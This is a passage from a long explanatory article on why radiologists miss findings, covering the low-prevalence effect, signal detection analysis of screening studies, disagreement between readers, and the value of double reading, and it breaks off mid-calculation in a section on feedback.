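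Psychologists call this rise in the share of missed targets the prevalence effect. The total number of misses still falls as targets become rarer. At these rates, 1,000 displays would produce 35 misses at 50% prevalence and three at 1%. But the share matters to a woman with breast cancer because it is the chance that her cancer will be missed, and cancer is even rarer in breast screening than targets were in the experiment's 1% condition.

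### Why people miss rare targets

In 2010, Wolfe and Michael Van Wert proposed that rarity changes two decisions, including how much evidence people need before they report a target. They need more when targets are rare and less when nearly every display has one.

The other decision is when to stop looking. People who rarely find anything learn to give up sooner, and may never look at the target. Kunar cites an eye-tracking experiment in which people made fewer eye movements and more often failed to look at the target when it was rare. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, many misses of rare targets occur because people never look at them.

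In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Peltier and Becker (2017) had 141 students look for a letter T among 24 similar shapes. Accuracy, measured as hits minus false alarms, was 0.56 when half of the displays contained a T and 0.40 when a tenth did. When targets were rare, students who searched longer before answering "absent" tended to be much more accurate (r = 0.79). This correlation doesn't show that the extra time improved accuracy, and they note that forcing people to respond more slowly did not help in earlier experiments. Extra time may help only if people use it to search.

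Radiologists also spend less time on an image when they expect little disease. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* describes two studies by Reed and colleagues, each with 22 experienced radiologists who read 30 chest films. Half of the films were normal, but the researchers told the radiologists to expect 9, 15 or 22 abnormal ones. The radiologists averaged 8 to 10 seconds on each normal film when they expected the fewest abnormalities, and 17 to 18 seconds when they expected the most.

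The shorter search did not necessarily make the radiologists less accurate. In *Do prevalence expectations affect patterns of visual search and decision-making*, Mallett, Fanshawe and colleagues report that earlier eye-tracking studies of chest films found that radiologists looked longer when they expected higher prevalence, but their accuracy did not differ. However, the lowest prevalence that Reed's radiologists were told was 30%, about a hundred times the prevalence in breast screening.

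In 2007, Fleck and Mitroff proposed a third explanation, that people see the target but press the "absent" key out of habit. When they let people correct their answers, the prevalence effect disappeared. According to Peltier and Becker, neither they nor Wolfe's group could reproduce this result, and Mitroff later reported a prevalence effect. Mistaken keypresses may account for some misses in the laboratory, but they are less likely to cause misses in radiology, where the reader has to write a report.

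### A hundred mammograms in a working clinic

Testing radiologists at a realistic prevalence is difficult because it takes many cases. At 2% prevalence, 2,000 images contain only 40 targets, and no radiologist can read 2,000 cases in an afternoon. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe therefore ran their test in a hospital's breast screening service (*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, 2013).

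Birdwell, a radiologist, chose 100 mammograms, 50 from women with cancer and 50 from women who showed no sign of it for at least two more years. Over nine months, the researchers slipped these cases into the service's normal work under fictitious names. The 14 participating radiologists had agreed to be in a study, but none reported recognising a planted case. Each case went to only one radiologist, who found out it was planted only when trying to file an abnormal report. Cancer was still rare, since the planted cases raised its prevalence only from about 0.3% to about 1%.

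Nine months after this part of the study ended, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours. Half of the cases showed cancer.

The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory (p < 0.005). They called 20% of the normal cases abnormal in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, but this difference was not significant. The six radiologists who took part in both halves had read 41% of the planted cases in the clinic. Evans and colleagues found the same pattern when they used only these six radiologists' readings, though with less statistical power.

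The clinic's radiologists missed 15 cancers. In the laboratory, all six readers found seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. One of the seven was a 10-millimetre cluster of calcifications in a 56-year-old woman, which the researchers had rated at the highest level of difficulty.

The seven cancers show that some of the clinic's misses were well within the radiologists' ability, but they are weaker evidence for a prevalence effect than they seem. If each of the six readers had an independent 12% chance of missing any given cancer, all six would find it 46% of the time (0.88⁶), which is close to the observed seven out of 15 (47%). Readers are inconsistent enough that the next six will often all find a cancer that one reader missed, whatever the prevalence. The main evidence for a prevalence effect is therefore the difference between the two miss rates.

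### A stricter threshold or poorer discrimination?

The formulas for d′ and the criterion c show what changed between the clinic and the laboratory.

| | Clinic | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.70 (z = 0.524) | 0.88 (z = 1.175) |
| False positive rate | 0.20 (z = −0.842) | 0.27 (z = −0.613) |
| d′ | 0.524 + 0.842 = 1.37 | 1.175 + 0.613 = 1.79 |
| c | −½(0.524 − 0.842) = +0.16 | −½(1.175 − 0.613) = −0.28 |

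The criterion was stricter in the clinic, as the laboratory experiments would predict. But d′ was also lower, which would mean that the radiologists were worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue. If only the criterion had changed, readers with a d′ of 1.79 and a false positive rate of 20% would have missed 17% of cancers rather than 30%.

The fall in d′ may not be real, however. Each radiologist in the clinic saw only seven or eight of the planted cases, so Evans and colleagues treated all 14 radiologists as one reader. Pooling readers with different thresholds makes them look less skilled than they are. Suppose two radiologists each have a d′ of 1.8. The lax one finds 93% of cancers and wrongly flags 38% of normal cases, while the strict one finds 50% and wrongly flags 4%. If each reads half of the cases, their combined rates are about 72% and 21%, which give a d′ of only 1.38. The laboratory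 figures are also averages across readers, but the distortion may be smaller because the same six people read every case.

The samples were also small. With 50 cancers and 50 normal cases, each read once, the true d′ in the clinic could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.9, which includes the laboratory value.

An earlier laboratory study, by David Gur and colleagues in 2003, seems at first to contradict the clinical result. Evans and colleagues report that it found no change in the area under the ROC curve (AUC) when the prevalence of abnormalities varied. The study used chest images and compared residents, fellows and board-certified radiologists. *Hip fracture or not?* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2023) reports that the study found no sign that experience altered the result. Gur's team concluded that any prevalence effect was marginal.

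Both results can be correct because the AUC doesn't depend on the reader's threshold. A radiologist with a d′ of 1.79 has an AUC of about 0.90, whether they miss 12% of cancers with 27% false positives or, with a stricter threshold, miss 30% with 10% false positives. A study that reported only the AUC would not show this increase in missed cancers. Gur and colleagues reanalysed their data in 2008 and found that the readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence in a way that fits a shift in threshold. Gur's original AUC result therefore conflicts only with the fall in d′, which is the least secure part of the clinical study.

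Later research mostly supports a change in threshold. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, most of them laboratory experiments. People were stricter about reporting a target when targets were rare, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, and the shift was larger when they learned after each answer whether it was right. d′ did not differ reliably (0.13 standard deviations, p = 0.27).

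The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when studies with weak results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria.

A stable d′ also doesn't rule out early quitting, because a less thorough search can look like a stricter threshold, as in the satisfaction of search experiments. Eye tracking is better evidence, and it suggests that people search less when targets are rare.

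### Other differences between the clinic and the laboratory

The two halves of Evans's study differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew that they were being tested and that their answers would not affect any patient. In the clinic, a false alarm would send a healthy woman for more tests. This difference alone could make radiologists more willing to report a doubtful shadow in the laboratory, whatever the prevalence. They also read the laboratory cases in one dedicated session, perhaps with fewer interruptions than in their daily work.

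The laboratory session always came second. Evans and colleagues doubt that the radiologists remembered cases from many months earlier, and removing every case that a radiologist had already seen did not change the pattern. The group of readers also differed between sessions, since only six of the 14 radiologists took part in the laboratory session. The researchers chose those six by availability, without knowing how well they had done in the clinic.

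Evans and colleagues argue that any effect of motivation should have gone the other way, because radiologists would try harder for what they believed were real patients. That is a fair reply to the suggestion that the radiologists were careless in the clinic, but it doesn't account for the different consequences of a false alarm in the two settings.

A cleaner comparison is hard to arrange. Radiologists in a screening clinic would notice if half of the mammograms suddenly showed cancer, and a laboratory study with 1% prevalence would require thousands of normal cases. Evans and colleagues suggest planting the same cases among the mammograms of women called back for further tests, since cancer is much more common in that group. Both sets of readings would then come from real clinical work, although radiologists have more reason to worry about a woman who has already been called back.

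Wolfe points out that the 30% miss rate is within the range that researchers estimate for real screening, and suggests that low prevalence might cause perhaps half of all misses there. That estimate assumes prevalence explains the whole gap between 30% and 12%. The agreement with real screening may also be a coincidence, since Birdwell chose cancers of varied difficulty and included some that another radiologist had reported as normal a year or two before diagnosis.

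### Do experts respond to rarity differently?

Expertise doesn't seem to protect people from the prevalence effect. Kunar cites studies where doctors missed a larger share of blood clots in the lung and wrist fractures when these were less common. Wolfe reports similar effects in specialists who check cervical smears for cancer and in newly trained airport screeners. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and untrained people in how much their thresholds shifted.

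Experts may still adjust less than novices when disease becomes rarer in a task they know. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, 25 untrained people and 21 professionals, mostly medical technologists, judged whether blood cells were cancerous. Partway through, the share of cancerous cells fell from 50% to 20%. With feedback after each answer, both groups became stricter about calling a cell cancerous, but the professionals changed less. Without feedback, neither group changed significantly.

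The professionals who began without feedback were already strict at 50% prevalence (c = 0.37), while untrained people who also began without feedback were close to neutral (c = 0.04). The professionals may have brought an expectation of rare disease from their work, although only nine of them did the task in this order. This would help to explain how a prevalence effect can arise in a screening clinic, where radiologists seldom learn whether they were right but already know that cancer is rare. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of task, people became stricter without feedback when the researchers told them the prevalence.

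Zhang and colleagues found that experts' and non-experts' results changed in opposite directions when fractures were rarer. They sent doctors and medical students two online sets of 50 hip X-rays, one with 40 fractures and one with ten. The experts were radiologists, orthopaedic specialists and emergency physicians, who see hip fractures in their daily work. The non-experts were medical students and doctors from other fields, such as paediatrics.

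| | 80% fractures | 20% fractures |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: fractures missed | 19.7% | 23.6% |
| Experts: criterion c | −0.07 | 0.05 |
| Non-experts: fractures missed | 27.9% | 24.6% |
| Non-experts: criterion c | 0.00 | −0.11 |

When fractures were rare, experts became slightly stricter about reporting them, while non-experts became slightly more willing to do so. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the non-experts didn't know how common hip fractures are and assumed that about half of the films would show one. A reader who expected that many but had found few might start to count doubtful films as fractures.

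The evidence for this reversal is weak. The difference between the groups was only just significant (p = 0.04), and neither group's change was significant by itself. The two sets also consisted mostly of different images, and one had only ten fractures, so a few unusual films could have affected the two groups differently. Still, the result fits the blood cell experiment, since in both, people's expectations seem to have mattered as well as the actual prevalence.

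*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2013) found no prevalence effect in radiologists. Ten radiologists and ten untrained people viewed 2,000 lung CT images, of which 40% contained a bulla (an air pocket that is usually harmless), 8% a hazy nodule that can be an early cancer, and 2% an obvious cancer. The radiologists missed 4.3% of the bullae but only 1.7% of the hazy nodules and 1.5% of the cancers. The untrained people missed 6.7%, 8.7% and 11.5%, but these differences were not significant.

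Nakashima and colleagues conclude that knowing how serious a lesion is can help radiologists overcome its rarity. That is plausible, and the experiment shows that radiologists can find a rare kind of lesion among common ones. But the task was much easier than screening. The lesions were large and distinct, and the radiologists had a d′ above 4. Half of the images contained a lesion, whereas almost every screening image is healthy, so the radiologists didn't get used to answering "normal" hundreds of times in a row.

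Recent studies have extended the effect to other tasks. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) lists skin lesions, targets in moving displays and driving hazards among the things people miss more often when they are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes the effect as stubborn. None of these studies repeats the test in a working clinic, so the main evidence about radiologists under normal conditions is still one study with 50 cancers.

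### When is a stricter threshold a mistake?

It often makes sense to demand more evidence for a rare event. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks they have seen a flying saucer and is almost certainly wrong. Similarly, a doubtful shadow on a mammogram is much less likely to be cancer when one woman in 300 has the disease than when one in two does.

Signal detection theory gives the threshold that causes the least total harm:

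c × d′ = ln[(1 − p) / p] − ln(harm of a miss / harm of a false alarm)

Here p is the prevalence and ln is the natural logarithm. The first term on the right makes the threshold stricter as disease becomes rarer, and the second makes it laxer as misses become more harmful. At 50% prevalence the first term is zero, so a reader who considers both errors equally bad should use a neutral threshold (c = 0). At 1% prevalence, the same reader with a d′ of 1.79 would make the fewest errors overall with a c of about 2.6, but would miss 95% of cancers and so be useless for screening.

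The radiologists in Evans's study came nowhere near this. With a d′ of 1.37 and a c of 0.16 at 1% prevalence, they acted as if a missed cancer was about 80 times as bad as a false alarm. If they assumed the clinic's usual prevalence of 0.3%, the ratio is about 270. These estimates are rough because they depend on the pooled d′, but they suggest that the radiologists already gave heavy weight to the harm of a miss.

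Whether radiologists should have accepted more false alarms to find more cancers is a value judgment. Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 30 of them have cancer. At the clinic's rates, radiologists would find 21 of the cancers and raise about 1,990 false alarms. At the laboratory's rates, they would find about 26 and raise about 2,690. Each extra cancer found would come with roughly 130 more false alarms, most of which would mean further tests and some weeks of worry. Someone who thinks missing a cancer is worse than raising those false alarms should want radiologists to read in the clinic as they did in the laboratory.

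Early quitting is harder to defend on these grounds than a stricter threshold. A radiologist who applies a stricter threshold has at least judged something they saw, but one who stops searching too soon may never look at an obvious tumour. Stopping early mainly saves time, which may help a busy department but not the patient whose scan is being read.

People may also find it hard to adjust their search to how much each target matters. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when these earned a higher reward than common ones. But when reward and prevalence favoured different targets, prevalence influenced their search more.

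## How far do expert readers disagree, and does a second reader help?

Radiologists who read the same images at the same prevalence still reach different conclusions, which researchers call interobserver disagreement. When a radiologist contradicts his or her own earlier reading, they call it intraobserver disagreement. Both affect the value of a common safeguard, a second reading by another radiologist. The second reader can catch a miss only by disagreeing with the first, so it matters how much readers disagree and why.

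### Agreement beyond chance

The share of cases on which two readers agree can be misleading when most cases are normal. Suppose two radiologists read the same 100 scans and each calls 10 abnormal, but only five scans are on both lists. They still agree on 90 of the 100 scans, including 85 that both call normal.

| | Second reader: abnormal | Second reader: normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader: abnormal | 5 | 5 | 10 |
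| First reader: normal | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 scans, which sounds impressive. But two people who each picked 10 scans at random would agree on about 82, because they would both call 81 normal and one abnormal. Kappa measures how far the readers got beyond this chance level, as a share of the distance they could have gone:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

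A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Researchers often label the values in between. *Subspecialty Second-Opinion in Multiple Myeloma CT* uses a common scale on which 0.21–0.40 is "fair", 0.41–0.60 "moderate" and 0.61–0.80 "good".

These labels hide a problem, because kappa depends on how common the disease is. Take two readers who each have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and whose errors are unrelated:

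| Prevalence | Agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 51% | 0.49 |
| 10% | 81% | 72% | 0.31 |
| 1% | 82% | 81% | 0.05 |

The readers' agreement has fallen from "moderate" to "poor", though both are as accurate as before. When disease is rare, most of their abnormal calls are false alarms, and in this example they raise them on different patients. Real readers often find the same harmless shadow suspicious, so kappa would probably fall less in practice. Still, a low kappa in a screening study may reflect the rarity of cancer more than the quality of the readers.

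### Ten radiologists and 150 mammograms

In the best-known study of disagreement in mammography, Elmore and colleagues (1994) gave the same 150 mammograms to ten radiologists. Twenty-seven were from women with cancer and 123 from women who showed no sign of it for three years. For each mammogram, the radiologists chose one of four categories, from "normal" to "suspicious for cancer", and recommended what to do next.

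The median weighted kappa between pairs of radiologists was 0.47. Weighted kappa counts a choice of neighbouring categories as partial agreement. All ten radiologists chose the same category for only nine of the 150 women, according to a Yale thesis on the same experiment (Howard, 1994, *Variability of radiologists' mammographic interpretations and recommendations for management*). One radiologist called 16% of the mammograms normal and another called 61% normal.

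For 25% of the women, at least one of the ten radiologists recommended routine follow-up while another recommended a biopsy. That figure depends heavily on the number of readers, since one dissenter is enough. Ten readers make 45 pairs for each woman, and only 3% of all pairs disagreed this sharply. The 3% is a better guide to how likely a second radiologist is to contradict the first, but it leaves out milder disagreements, such as one radiologist wanting a biopsy and another wanting more images.

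Radiologists sometimes agreed that a woman needed a biopsy but disagreed about the abnormality. When two or more recommended a biopsy for the same woman, they named different breasts in 9% of cases.

The radiologists worked without earlier mammograms, and the set contained many more doubtful cases than ordinary screening does. Howard expected both percentage agreement and kappa to be higher with a normal mix of patients. Percentage agreement probably would be higher, since readers easily agree about obviously healthy breasts, but kappa could well be lower because cancer would be much rarer.

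Afterwards, eight of the ten radiologists met to discuss six of the mammograms. One woman, who did not have cancer, had received every category from "normal" to "suspicious". A radiologist who had called her mammogram normal was shocked to see an asymmetry around one nipple and said, "I didn't see it". Another had seen asymmetry there but considered it harmless. Others had concentrated on some calcifications, which one considered irregular and others benign. Howard sorted the disagreements into three kinds: not seeing the same things, describing the same thing differently, and having different thresholds for concern. The radiologists were explaining decisions they had made months before, so their accounts are weak evidence of how common each kind is.

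### Disagreeing with oneself

Elmore's radiologists read the mammograms again five months later. Howard compared each radiologist's two readings of 50 of the mammograms and found a median weighted kappa of 0.57, a little higher than the 0.47 between radiologists. The gap was wider on whether to recommend a biopsy, at 0.71 compared with 0.49. The radiologists agreed with their own earlier readings more than with one another's, but far from perfectly.

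A study at Massachusetts General Hospital found no such advantage. As Brady describes it, three experienced abdominal radiologists each re-read 60 CT scans, 30 that they had reported themselves and 30 that colleagues had reported, without seeing the original reports. The new reading differed in a major way from a colleague's report in 26% of cases and from the radiologist's own report in 32%. With about 90 readings of each kind, this difference could easily be due to chance. The study suggests that much of the disagreement between radiologists comes from inconsistency within each of them, rather than from lasting differences in skill or style.

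In 2017, Richard Herzog and colleagues published a study in which a 63-year-old woman with back and leg pain had an MRI scan of her spine at ten different centres within three weeks. The ten reports contained 49 distinct findings. None appeared in all ten reports, and about a third appeared in only one. Some of this variation may come from differences between the scanners or from different views about which signs of wear are worth mentioning. Because the study covered one patient with many age-related changes, it is weak evidence of how often radiologists would disagree over a tumour.

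### When other readers decide the truth

If a case has only two possible answers and two readers disagree, one of them must be wrong, so their error rates must add up to at least the rate at which they disagree. Brady cites a study of emergency X-rays in which two readers had major disagreements in 5–9% of cases. Their average error rate was therefore at least 2.5–4.5%, and the study's own estimate was 3–6% per reader. The true rate could be higher, because two readers who agree can both be wrong.

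Disagreement between readers does not show which one was right. When researchers have no biopsy or follow-up results, they often use a panel of experts to decide, but the answer then depends on how they combine the experts' opinions.

The Lung Image Database Consortium, an American project that built a public collection of chest CTs for developing and testing software, shows how much the rule can matter. Four radiologists marked each of 1,018 scans, first alone and then after seeing the others' anonymous marks, and they did not have to agree. At least one radiologist marked 2,669 spots as nodules of 3 millimetres or more, but all four did so for only 928 of them, or 35%. A new reader who reported only those 928 would have a perfect score if the rule required marks from all four radiologists, but would miss 65% of the nodules if one radiologist's mark were enough.

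A majority vote, like the one in the veterans' tuberculosis study, is a common compromise. If three experts each miss 30% of real nodules, and their errors are independent, the vote will omit about 22% of the nodules because at least two experts missed them. A reader who found one of these nodules would be scored as making a false positive. If the experts tend to miss the same nodules, the vote will omit even more.

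Panels can still correct isolated slips. They also help with some questions, such as whether a report was reasonable, where people largely want to know what other radiologists think. But radiologists can disagree even about how important a difference between reports is. In the multiple myeloma study, two radiologists graded the differences between original reports and specialist second opinions. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.67, and they settled the remaining differences in their grades by consensus.

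Surgery provides a check that does not depend on other radiologists. *Discrepancy Rates in Acute Abdominal CT* compared CT reports with surgeons' findings in 71 emergency cases and found major discrepancies in 11 (15%). Like biopsy, however, this check leaves out patients who were sent home because a radiologist missed something.

### Skill or threshold?

Two radiologists may disagree because one is better at recognising cancer or because one is more willing to report it. Beam, Layde and Sullivan (1996), in *Variability in the interpretation of screening mammograms by US radiologists*, had 108 radiologists from 50 randomly chosen American centres read the same 79 mammograms. The radiologists' sensitivity ranged over at least 40 percentage points, and the share of healthy women they would send for biopsy ranged over at least 45. The area under the ROC curve, which does not depend on how willing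 a radiologist is to report cancer, varied by up to 11 points.

This contrast suggests that thresholds account for much of the variation. But 11 points of area is a bigger difference in skill than it may seem. In the simple version of signal detection theory, an area of 0.85 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.5, and an area of 0.96 to about 2.5. If two readers with these areas both gave false alarms on 10% of healthy women, the first would find about 57% of cancers and the second about 88%.

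Howard's thesis gives results for each radiologist at both readings, from which d′ and the criterion c can be calculated. Three of the ten show the range:

| Reader | Cancers called suspicious | Healthy women called suspicious | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first reading | 85% | 7% | 2.5 | 0.22 |
| A, second reading | 74% | 7% | 2.1 | 0.42 |
| D, first reading | 74% | 15% | 1.7 | 0.20 |
| D, second reading | 85% | 19% | 1.9 | −0.08 |
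| J, first reading | 37% | 3% | 1.5 | 1.11 |
| J, second reading | 30% | 1% | 1.8 | 1.43 |

At the first reading, Reader D called twice as many cancers suspicious as Reader J did, although their d′ was nearly the same. They differed almost entirely in their thresholds, and J was just as strict five months later. Reader A seemed much more skilled than D at first, but most of that advantage had disappeared by the second reading. With only 27 cancers, changing three answers shifts sensitivity by 11 percentage points, so apparent differences in skill can easily be due to chance. The clinical histories supplied with some films may also have changed between readings.

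J also looks less dangerous when judged by what the radiologists recommended rather than what they called the abnormality. J recommended immediate further tests for 74% of the women with cancer and 11% of the healthy women, while A recommended them for 93% and 57%. By this measure, J missed seven cancers and A missed two, but A would have sent about 70 of the 123 healthy women for further tests, compared with J's 14. J's d′ for this decision is about 1.9 and A's is 1.3, the reverse of their order in the table.

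A study of lymph nodes in rectal cancer also found lower sensitivity in a more skilled reader, and it used a firmer reference standard. In *Development and validation of a high-resolution T2WI-based radiomic signature*, three radiologists judged 604 nodes on MRI, and pathologists determined which were malignant. The senior radiologist had a d′ of about 1.4, twice that of the mid-career radiologist, but found only 39% of the malignant nodes, compared with 55%. The senior radiologist was much stricter about calling a node malignant, and wrongly did so for 5% of benign nodes, compared with 29% for the mid-career radiologist.

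### Variation in ordinary practice

Radiologists' accuracy also varies widely in everyday work. OBG Management's *Do radiologists vary widely in how they interpret diagnostic mammograms?* (2008) summarises a study of 123 radiologists who read 35,895 mammograms of women with symptoms between 1996 and 2003. Their sensitivity ranged from 27% to 100%, with a median of 79%, and their false positive rates ranged from 0% to 16%. Sensitivity varied greatly even among radiologists with similar false positive rates, which suggests differences in skill. But each radiologist read fewer than 300 of these mammograms on average, and only a small share would have shown cancer, so the extremes are probably partly due to chance.

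Some of the variation comes from the patients. AHRQ's *Community radiologists vary widely in how they interpret the same screening mammograms* describes Elmore's later study of 24 radiologists in New England, whose false positive rates ranged from 2.6% to 15.9%. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, radiologists and testing conditions, the range narrowed to between 3.5% and 7.9%. Despite the title, the radiologists had read different women's mammograms, so some may have had harder cases.

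Digital mammography has not removed the variation among radiologists. In 2017, the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a network of American screening registries, reported that almost half of its radiologists called back a larger share of women than professional guidelines recommend.

Identifying the weaker readers is hard. UChicago Medicine's *Ability to read mammograms varies widely* describes a 1998 test in which 75 general radiologists found an average of 70% of cancers and three specialists found 81%. The generalists' opinions of their own expertise were only weakly related to their scores. Clinical records are of limited help because each radiologist sees so few cancers. The National Academies report that American rules require a radiologist to read at least 960 mammograms every two years. In a screening population, about three or four of those would show cancer, which is far too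 few to tell whether a radiologist finds 70% of cancers or 90%.

In *The Accuracy of Mammographic Interpretation*, an editorial published with Elmore's study, Kopans (1994) found the variation unsurprising because people in every line of work differ in skill. That is true, but the remedy depends on how radiologists differ. A common guideline could bring their readings closer together if they differ mainly in threshold, but could make things worse if they differ mainly in skill.

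### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

Chan and colleagues found a way to separate skill from threshold without giving every radiologist the same images. They used chest X-rays from emergency departments in American veterans' hospitals, where the choice of radiologist depends largely on who is on duty. Radiologists working at the same place and time should therefore get similar patients, with about the same share having pneumonia.

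For each radiologist, the researchers could observe two quantities. One was the share of patients with a pneumonia diagnosis. The other was the share who left without the diagnosis but received it within the next few days, which the researchers treated as misses. If the underlying share of patients with pneumonia is known, simple arithmetic gives the false positives:

false positives = diagnoses + misses − patients with pneumonia

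Suppose two radiologists each see 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have pneumonia:

| | Diagnoses | Misses | Correct diagnoses | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First radiologist | 110 | 15 | 85 | 25 |
| Second radiologist | 150 | 25 | 75 | 75 |

If the two radiologists were equally skilled and differed only in their threshold for diagnosing pneumonia, the one who diagnosed more patients would miss fewer cases. The second radiologist diagnoses more and also misses more, so they must differ in skill. This holds whatever share of patients have pneumonia, as long as the share is the same for both.

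Chan and colleagues found that radiologists with higher diagnosis rates tended to have higher miss rates. They fitted a model in which each radiologist has a level of skill and a threshold for diagnosis, and estimated that differences in skill could explain 39% of the variation in diagnoses.

The model may also explain why less skilled radiologists diagnose more. According to Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill*, radiologists seem to regard missing a pneumonia as worse than treating a healthy patient. A less skilled radiologist is unsure about more patients and errs on the side of diagnosing them. They may be choosing a sensible threshold for their skill. If a hospital told the second radiologist in the table to diagnose only 110 patients, the false positives would fall but the misses would rise above 25, whereas better training could reduce both.

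The argument depends on radiologists seeing similar patients, because one who regularly gets sicker patients may diagnose more and miss more without being less skilled. It also depends on patients with missed pneumonia being equally likely to get a later diagnosis, whoever read their X-ray. Some missed cases will clear up undiagnosed, and some patients will develop pneumonia only after the visit, but these errors barely distort the comparison if they affect all radiologists alike. The finding that skill differs is more secure than the 39% share of variation attributed to it. Chan and colleagues say that the data identify skill and preferences only partially, so that figure also depends on the form of their model.

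### What a second reader can catch

In double reading, two radiologists interpret each scan independently. If each misses 30% of cancers and their errors are unrelated, both will miss the same cancer only 9% of the time (0.30 × 0.30). But some cancers are hard for everyone. If m is each reader's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is:

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

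If each reader misses 30% of findings and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both readers miss 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.30 × 0.70, or 19.5%, of findings. The second reader then catches about a third of the first reader's misses, compared with 70% if their misses were independent. With a correlation of 1, the second reader catches none.

Radiologists' errors overlap. In *Clinical application of chest CT image screening combined with nanopore targeted sequencing* (2026), three radiologists looked for tuberculosis on CT scans. Among 55 patients with the disease, they missed 15, 17 and 9. All three missed the same five patients, but if their errors had been independent, they would have had fewer than one missed patient in common on average.

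When a positive reading from any one of the three radiologists counted as a positive result, specificity fell to 53%, compared with 82%, 74% and 63% for the readers alone. Compared with the most sensitive radiologist, the three together found four more patients with tuberculosis and raised about 31 more false alarms. Their combined d′ was about 1.4, no better than the best single reader's 1.5, so in this study adding readers had much the same effect as lowering one reader's threshold. Requiring two radiologists to agree raised specificity to 82–86% but lowered sensitivity to 62–69%.

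Beam, Sullivan and Layde formed 131 pairs of radiologists from a national sample for their 1996 study, *Effect of human variability on independent double reading in screening mammography*. Adding a second reader increased the average radiologist's true positive rate by 8–14% and the false positive rate by 4–10%, but the effect varied widely between pairs. Some radiologists found many more cancers with few extra false alarms, while others found few more cancers and had many extra false alarms. A more experienced partner did not necessarily help a less experienced one find more cancers. This may be because a partner helps by noticing different cancers, which experience alone does not guarantee.

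Many screening programmes limit the false alarms through arbitration. When the two readers disagree, a third radiologist decides whether to call the woman back, or the radiologists discuss the case and decide together. The table shows how the options might compare for 10,000 women, 40 of whom have cancer. It assumes that each reader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and that their errors correlate at 0.5. The last row also assumes that, among the women on whom the first two readers disagree, the third calls back three-quarters of those with cancer and 30% of those without.

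| Who is called back | Cancers found | Healthy women called back |
|---|---|---|
| Women flagged by a single reader | 32 | 996 |
| Women flagged by either of two readers | 35 | 1,444 |
| Women flagged by both readers | 29 | 548 |
| Women flagged by both, or by one and the third reader | 34 | 817 |

A single reader could also find 35 cancers by using a lower threshold, but would then call back about 1,700 healthy women instead of 1,444. The second reader therefore adds some information in this example, though a single reader could achieve much of the gain in cancers found. Arbitration is more attractive because it finds more cancers than a single reader and calls back fewer healthy women.

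In a 2008 meta-analysis of clinical evidence, Paul Taylor and Henry Potts found that double reading with arbitration raised the odds of detecting a cancer by between 2% and 15% compared with single reading, and lowered the odds of a recall by 4–8%. These gains are modest, as one would expect if the two readers tend to miss the same cancers. Arbitration cannot recover the cancers that both readers miss (about five of the 40 in the table), because the third reader never sees them.

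### Findings that neither reader expects

Two readers with the same task are likely to miss the same things. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, 66% of radiologists who were marking lung nodules failed to report a large breast tumour. Even if their misses were independent, two such radiologists would both miss it 44% of the time. They would probably do worse, since the same instruction would draw both readers' attention away from the breast. A second reader with the checklist from the follow-up study would be far more useful, though only for findings on the checklist. Only 3% of readers with the checklist missed the tumour, so the pair would both miss it about 2% of the time.

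*Incidental Malignancies in the Emergency Department* (2026) gives a less artificial example, in which ten physicians reviewed CT scans that included nine cancers an emergency department had missed. Each physician found between two and four of the nine. If each physician had a 75% chance of missing a given cancer and their errors were independent, two physicians would both miss it 56% of the time. This would happen more often if the same cancers were hard for both. These nine cancers were a difficult selection because someone had already missed them.

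But radiologists found all nine when they wrote their formal reports. They had more relevant training, and their job was to review the whole scan, whereas emergency physicians need to find out quickly why a patient is ill. The comparison can't show which difference mattered more, but either would make the second reader's errors less like the first reader's.

Specialist second opinions often change a report for similar reasons. Brady cites a study in which neuroradiologists re-read brain and spine scans reported by general radiologists and found major discrepancies in 13% and minor ones in 21%. A changed report is not always more accurate, and without a biopsy or follow-up the specialist's opinion is unconfirmed. Still, a hospital that wants a second reader to catch unexpected findings has reason to choose someone with a different specialty or a different question to answer, rather than another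 radiologist who would repeat the same search.

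## Can practice and feedback remove these errors?

A second reader can catch some of the first reader's misses, but the first reader may keep making the same mistakes. Practice could reduce misses if radiologists learned from them. Residents improve quickly when senior colleagues correct their readings. Once they qualify, they read many more scans but hear much less about which readings were wrong.

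### What radiologists hear about their own decisions

Wolfe writes that experts in the clinic get "only partial feedback, at best". If a radiologist calls a mammogram abnormal, the woman has further tests, and the clinic usually knows within weeks whether she has cancer. Nobody checks a mammogram that the radiologist calls normal. Some missed cancers are never discovered, and others may be found a year or two later, when the woman finds a lump or attends her next screening. Even then, a different radiologist may learn of the miss.

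Suppose that 4 in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, that a radiologist misses 30% of the cancers, and that news of half the misses eventually reaches that radiologist. The number of screens for each miss the radiologist hears about is:

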